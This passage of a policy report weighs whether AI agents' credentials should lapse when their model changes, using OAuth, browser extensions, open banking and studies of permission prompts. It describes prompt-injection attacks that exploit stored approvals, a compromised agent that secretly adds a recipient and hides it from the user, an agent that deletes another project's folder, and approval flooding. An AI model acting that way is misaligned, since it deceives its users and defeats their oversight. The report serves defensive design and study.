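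### Separate fields for the program and its version

*OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol* (Richer, Jones and colleagues, 2015) defines two fields that a client can provide to identify its software when it registers with an authorization server. The `software_id` should stay the same across updates and for every copy of the program, while the `software_version` should change with every update.

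The standard doesn't require servers to support either of these fields, but they must ignore any field they don't understand. Unless the values come in a signed statement about the software, servers must treat them as the client's own claims, because a malicious program could copy another program's identifier and version. If a client is meant to have only one copy and a second registers with the same identifier and version, the server should treat the new registration as suspect and reject it.

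No rule requires a server to end a grant or ask the user again when the version changes. The standard lets each developer decide what counts as an update, and it defines only how to check whether two versions are the same, not which is newer. A server that follows it can tell that 7.3 and 8.0 are different, but needs some other agreement to enforce a rule such as "version 7 or later."

*OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a newer OAuth draft, identifies a client by the web address where it publishes its details. If the client moves to a new address, servers treat it as a new client, and users may have to approve it again. If its published details change significantly, the draft still lets the server decide what to do. The server may cancel existing grants, ask for new consent or do something else, depending on how much risk it accepts. The draft's examples of such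 details include the client's keys, name and logo, none of which would change if the model behind a purchasing agent were replaced.

In March 2026, the GitHub contributor itsvs suggested using `software_version` in these documents (*Add software_version to identify metadata changes*, 2026). itsvs first argued that servers "should" treat versions with different capabilities as different clients, but changed "should" to "may" five days later.

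### Browser extensions and new permissions

Browser extensions are probably the closest precedent for agents, since outside developers write them and they act within the user's accounts. Chrome normally installs their updates without the user's approval. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts it.

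Many updates don't meet that condition. Some permissions, such as the one for setting alarms, have no warning. Oliver Dunk, replying to Lobanov (2025) in *Extension new permissions*, adds that Chrome doesn't ask again if the user has already agreed to something broader. An extension that can already read every website could therefore add a permission for one shop's site without a prompt. Chromium's *Extension Permissions* explains that Chrome is meant to show as few warnings as it can while keeping them accurate, which makes sense if people stop reading prompts they see often.

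Chromium also distinguishes an extension's granted permissions, which are the most it may have, from its active permissions, which are the ones it has now. This is close to Zhang and Zhang's distinction between an effect ceiling and active authority. In both designs, the user has to agree before the maximum can rise.

Chrome compares an extension's permissions before and after an update, so it can miss changes in behavior. In a 2018 forum thread, *Will adding 'match_about_blank*, a developer asked about a setting that makes an extension's scripts also run on blank pages. The reply was that this change alone shouldn't disable the extension, because it adds no permission. Similarly, an extension that can already read the user's email could start copying messages to a stranger after an update, and Chrome wouldn't prompt the user for approval if the permissions stayed the same.

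The user also relies on whoever controls future updates. Google's *permission warnings* tells developers to keep their private key safe because they will need it to update the extension. A developer who sold the extension could hand over the key, and the users' old approvals would then benefit a company they had never heard of.

### How far the comparison holds

In most of these systems, software keeps its access after an ordinary update from the same source, and a separate check handles more important updates. That check is the security version number (SVN) in SGX and the list of permissions for extensions. OAuth has a field for the version but leaves any check to the server. Systems still tie access to an exact measurement of the software where a lockout is acceptable or where there is another way in, such as BitLocker's recovery password.

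This experience supports letting credentials survive routine updates to an agent. It is weaker evidence about a change of model, because a signer knows more about ordinary code than a provider knows about a new model. The vendor of a Linux release can read every line that changed since the last one, though it will still miss some mistakes, and Poettering assumes that all software regularly contains vulnerabilities. A model provider has no comparable list of changes in behavior. Google could have signed both versions of the model in the mock-shop experiment, and the signatures would not have shown that the new one tended to choose a different lamp.

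Version numbers like the SVN also rest on the assumption that newer software is at least as safe as older software. This is reasonable for a release that fixes a security hole, and a provider could use the same method to block a model that follows instructions hidden in product listings. But a new model can be safer in general and still be worse at buying office supplies. If the grant accepted only the newest version, the firm couldn't go back to the model that worked well on day 29.

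The better approach also depends on the kind of harm a flawed version could do. Once a flawed program has read a sealed password, nobody can undo the disclosure, so there is good reason to keep unfamiliar versions out. The marketplace can cap what a new purchasing model spends, so the extension approach suits it better. An agent with access to the firm's confidential price list is more like the program with the password.

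An enclave's signer is also typically the company that built it, not the principal, and the computer's owner may have no say in which new versions can read the secrets. SGX does let the owner change one value that makes every sealed secret on the computer unreadable, but the owner can't use this to block only one bad update. If a purchasing grant accepted any model its provider had signed, the firm would be in much the same position, because it would be approving models that the provider hadn't yet built.

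With signed policies, however, the firm could hold the signing key instead of the provider. The manager could approve a grant that accepts any configuration signed with that key. Once the new model passed its trial purchases, the firm would sign the configuration, and the authorization server would issue tokens without asking the manager again. Without signed receipts, the firm still wouldn't notice if the alias moved to a different model.

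The firm would also have to decide who holds the key. Engineers could use it to approve their own changes, while a purchasing manager would again have to approve every update, though now with test results.

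## What asking for consent again costs and whether it protects

A purchasing manager who is asked to approve every update protects the firm only if they read each request and sometimes refuse. Whether they do depends partly on how many requests arrive.

### How often a grant would lapse

Providers release new models every few months. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (early 2026) refers to Opus 4.6. Easton's agent moved to Opus 4.8 in June. By August 7, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported tests of Opus 5 and mentioned Opus 4.7 as an older model. A firm that always used the newest Opus would have updated at least three times in about seven months, or roughly five times a year.

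At six updates a year, a new version arrives about every 61 days. A 90-day grant tied to one exact version would lapse once or twice in that period, with about equal odds. Staying on a fixed version postpones the lapse only until the provider retires that version.

Suppose the firm has five agents and each uses eight services. The number of approvals depends mainly on who asks.

| Who asks the manager | Approvals per update | Six model updates a year | 26 configuration changes a year |
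|---|---|---|---|
| Every service, about every agent | 40 | 240 | 1,040 |
| Every agent, once | 5 | 30 | 130 |
| The firm, with one notice for all five agents | 1 | 6 | 26 |

The last column applies to designs like Goswami's, which also hash the agent's instructions, if the firm changes something every two weeks.

At a minute each, 240 approvals take four hours a year, which most firms could accept. Waiting for the answers may be a bigger problem. If the manager takes a working day to respond to each request and the agents stop in the meantime, each agent loses six working days a year, even when every update is fine.

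### What people do with permission prompts

The best recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users for permission before running most commands. In the early 2026 post, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts. By August they accepted 97 percent.

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

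Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. Anthropic's automatic check, in which another model reviews each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the check had let through. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, but the stakes were the same throughout a session, so they don't easily explain why refusals fell.

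The manager's 240 requests a year come to about five a week, so the 5 percent figure is probably too pessimistic. But even 17 percent would be poor protection, and the testers had the advantage of seeing a dangerous command on the screen, whereas the manager would see only the name of a new model.

More encouragingly, Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. Some may simply want a different plan, but people do seem to push back when a request describes work they understand.

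People who get too many prompts also find ways to stop them. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A firm facing 1,040 approvals a year might have its pipeline sign every configuration automatically.

### Asking about reach instead of versions

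*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents a different trigger for asking for consent. Its software, ConLeash, sits between an agent and its Model Context Protocol tools and describes each tool call by four properties: its input, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting.

The values of each property run from narrow to broad. For a file search, they might go from one file to its folder and then to the whole computer. If the user has approved a boundary φ′, a later call φ goes ahead without a prompt when

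φ ⊑ φ′

which means that φ is no broader than φ′ on any of the four properties. ConLeash also checks narrower limits, such as a particular folder. Otherwise, it asks the user and offers several scopes to choose from. Users can also write rules in ordinary language, such as "never send files outside this project to other people", which block a call even if an earlier approval covers it.

In a replay of 50 real sessions from six developers at two companies, 291 of 1,435 tool calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of these, Anthropic's automatic check caught six, and an ordinary "always allow" setting caught none.

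The check looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, which helps explain why that last result seems to conflict with Anthropic's study, where the same kind of check blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted another project's folder, and the check treated this as a routine file operation. Li and colleagues also used ConLeash's own definition of a boundary to decide which calls crossed one, so the comparison favors their design.

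Sixteen people then tried ConLeash and ordinary prompts on six tasks, three with each. Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with ordinary prompts. The ConLeash permissions were narrower, and earlier approvals covered 41.9 percent of tool calls. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash. Before the test, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of them. The study was small and mainly measured choices and preferences, not whether people refused more harmful actions.

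None of ConLeash's four properties describes the model, so a new version inherits the old approvals without a prompt. ConLeash would prompt the manager if the purchasing agent's new model tried to open the firm's supplier contracts, but not if it bought toner the firm couldn't use from the approved marketplace.

### The 90-day rule in open banking

European banks have tried making millions of people renew delegated access. Open banking lets customers give an outside app, such as a budgeting tool, access to their bank account. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) required strong customer authentication, typically a password plus a code on a phone, every time such an app fetched account information.

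The European Banking Authority (EBA), which wrote the detailed rules, feared this would make the apps unworkable. It allowed banks to skip the login for balances and recent transactions if the customer authenticated on first access and at least every 90 days afterward. The rules took effect on September 14, 2019.

According to the EBA's *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022), some banks asked customers to log in again every 90 days, some more often, and some every time the account was accessed. The dates also differed from bank to bank. At 90-day intervals, a customer with accounts at four banks would face about 16 logins a year to keep one budgeting app working.

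Many didn't bother. The Financial Data and Technology Association, a lobby group for the apps' makers, collected figures from its members in mid-2020. The Paypers' *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90-day reauthentication*, by the head of the group's European branch, puts the loss of customers at 13 to 65 percent, depending on the business model. At one firm, out of every 100 customers:

- About 27 authenticated again on day 90.
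- About 40 did so later, after an interruption.
- About 33 didn't do so at all, although more than half of these logged in to the app after day 90.

A trade association gave Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) a figure of 20 to 40 percent (Duncan, 2021, *FCA 90-day rule change ‘huge win’ for Open Banking industry*).

These numbers come from firms that wanted the rule changed, and there is no comparison group to separate out the customers who would have left anyway. The FCA said in its *Regulator Assessment* (2021) that it knew of no data to predict how much customer losses would fall without the rule. But people who log in to an app after their connection lapses probably still want it, so in their case the request caused the loss.

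In November 2021, Britain's FCA announced an exemption that lets a bank authenticate the customer only when an app first accesses the account, instead of repeatedly. The app then asks the customer every 90 days whether they still want to share the data, and one question can cover all four banks. Hogan Lovells' *SCA-RTS* notes that banks could choose whether to use the exemption, although the FCA strongly encouraged it.

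Three of the 90 respondents to the FCA's consultation opposed ending the 90-day login. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA, would have preferred a login every six months or a year. It saw some friction as desirable because letting access lapse protects inactive customers. For example, an app the customer stopped using two years ago can't keep reading their account.

After 1,278 responses, the EBA extended the period between logins from 90 to 180 days and proposed making the exemption compulsory for banks when the customer uses an app. A bank can still demand a login if it has good reason to suspect fraud. The EU's new rules applied from July 25, 2023, according to FIN's *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023* (2022). Some respondents wanted to keep 90 days because of the fraud risk, while others wanted a year or no renewal at all. The EBA replied that only a change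 to PSD2 could abolish renewal.

The EBA also considered making all customers authenticate on the day the new rules began. It decided against this because customers who had just authenticated might not understand why they had to do it again. A manager who approves the purchasing agent on Monday could be just as puzzled to get another request on Wednesday because the agent has a new model.

The comparison with agents is inexact because the exemption covered reading account information rather than spending money, and the requests came on a schedule instead of when the app changed. Periodic renewal is good at ending forgotten grants but can't detect a change in the software. The loss figures are good evidence that asking again loses customers when they have to log in at each service separately, but they don't show how much it protects people because they don't measure the fraud that the logins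 prevented.

### When an old approval meets new circumstances

Not asking again is also risky. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that store a user's approvals and reuse them in later tasks. An approval that was sensible for the original task can later let the agent take a harmful action without asking the user, for example after it reads hostile text in another project.

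Stored approvals cover far more in some products than in others. After one ordinary task, the agent Goose allowed every later test action that would otherwise have required approval. OpenAI's Codex, which matches approvals more narrowly, allowed 12 percent of such actions after 64 tasks.

One study ran 508 simulated attacks against agents using six models, first with no stored approvals and then with approvals stored from up to 64 harmless tasks. The stored approvals raised the attacks' success rate by as much as 35.1 percentage points. In live tests of three coding agents on 55 cases, they raised it by an average of 24.9 points.

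The model stayed the same within each comparison, so a credential naming the exact version would not have stopped any of these attacks. But the results differed widely between models. With approvals from 64 tasks, attacks succeeded in 35.1 percent of cases against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and in none against Claude Sonnet 5, which almost never attempted the harmful action.

A firm could collect broad approvals for months while using Claude Sonnet 5 and see no harm, then switch to a cheaper model that is much easier to manipulate. The old approvals would then become dangerous. This is one of the better arguments for acting when the model changes. The firm could revoke old approvals whenever it moves to a model that hasn't passed a test for this weakness.

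Asking again would probably prevent less harm than the simulated attacks suggest. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it goes through without a new approval, so in effect they assume the user refuses every harmful request. If users refused only 13.6 percent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, asking again would cut the success rate against Gemini from about 35 percent to about 30 percent.

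Narrower approvals prevented far more attacks. When each approval covered only the exact resource the user had seen, attacks on the four vulnerable models succeeded in 1.2 to 3.9 percent of cases. Limiting approvals to the current task brought the rate to zero, but the user then had to approve the same actions again in the next task.

### Asking less often and showing more

The firm can save the manager's attention for decisions that need it by automatically reissuing credentials for updates within the range of changes the grant allows. The manager would then hear only about new providers, new tools and failed tests.

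One notice can also cover many services, as in the British reform. In the worked example, a single notice for all five agents cuts 240 approvals to six. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* describes a requirement in the EU's next payment rules for dashboards where customers can monitor, withdraw or restore the access they have given to apps. A similar page for agents could list every service each agent may use and the model it runs on. But one careless click on a combined notice affects 40 grants at once, so a combined notice works only if people read it.

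Reviewing only riskier actions also reduces prompts. In the system Anthropic described in an early 2026 post, Claude Code can read files and edit the current project without this review. A second model checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. After it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic advises against using the check in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

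In this arrangement, another model handles approvals, and that model gets updated too. Zhang and Zhang would treat such an update as a change to enforcement, which needs approval from outside the agent. That seems right for a model that checks every purchase, because a bad update to it could affect all five agents.

When a person does have to decide, what the approval screen shows matters a great deal. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, consider a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. A compromised agent adds an attacker as a hidden recipient and leaves this out of its description. If the screen shows the agent's description, the user sees nothing wrong.

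Their alternative works like this:

1. A gateway outside the agent's control intercepts the email and stores its exact contents and recipients.
2. The gateway creates the approval screen from that stored action, so both recipients appear. Any explanation from the agent goes in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The user approves on a phone, which signs a hash of the action.
4. The gateway carries out only the stored action, and only once.

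The researchers gave both displays to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email with the hidden copy when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the gateway's screen. Across all the attacks, the share they caught rose from 30 percent with the description to 98 percent with the screen. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials.

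No people took part, so the results don't show how a busy manager would perform. Kodathala and colleagues also found that flooding a simulated human approver with requests still worked 45 to 60 percent of the time. Approving on a second device had no measurable benefit over using a trustworthy screen on the agent's own computer.

A model update is harder to display because it isn't a single action. The firm's testing system could create the notice from the results of trial purchases. It might report that, in 200 trial orders, the new model paid 3 percent less than the old one but bought the wrong item nine times instead of four. A purchasing manager can judge that trade-off without knowing anything about models.

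### A trial of re-consent

Researchers could compare these approaches by randomly assigning firms that use AI purchasing agents to three groups for a year. In the first group, a manager would approve every update. In the second, a manager would approve only material changes, such as a new provider, a new tool or a clear fall in the quality of trial purchases. The third group would not ask for consent again and would serve as the comparison group that the open-banking figures lack.

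The researchers would secretly include some faulty updates, perhaps a model that confuses single items with packs of 12, and simulate the resulting orders so that nobody lost money. They would count the faulty updates that managers refused and those that never reached a manager because the rules classed them as minor. They would also record how long agents were idle, how many firms switched to blanket approval and how many stopped using their agents. Because many open-banking customers came back after day 90, the researchers should follow firms for a few months after they leave.

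The two main outcomes need very different sample sizes. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 13.6 to 25 percent in refusals of faulty updates, the researchers would need about 185 independent decisions per group. Detecting a fall from 10 to 7 percent in the share of firms that give up would take about 1,350 firms per group, so a large agent platform would probably have to run the trial.

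If managers who saw every update stopped 30 of 100 faulty ones, and managers who saw only material changes stopped 28, few firms would want the extra consent requests. If the second group stopped only 10 because the rules had classed most of the faulty updates as minor, firms would need to improve the rules or ask about every update.
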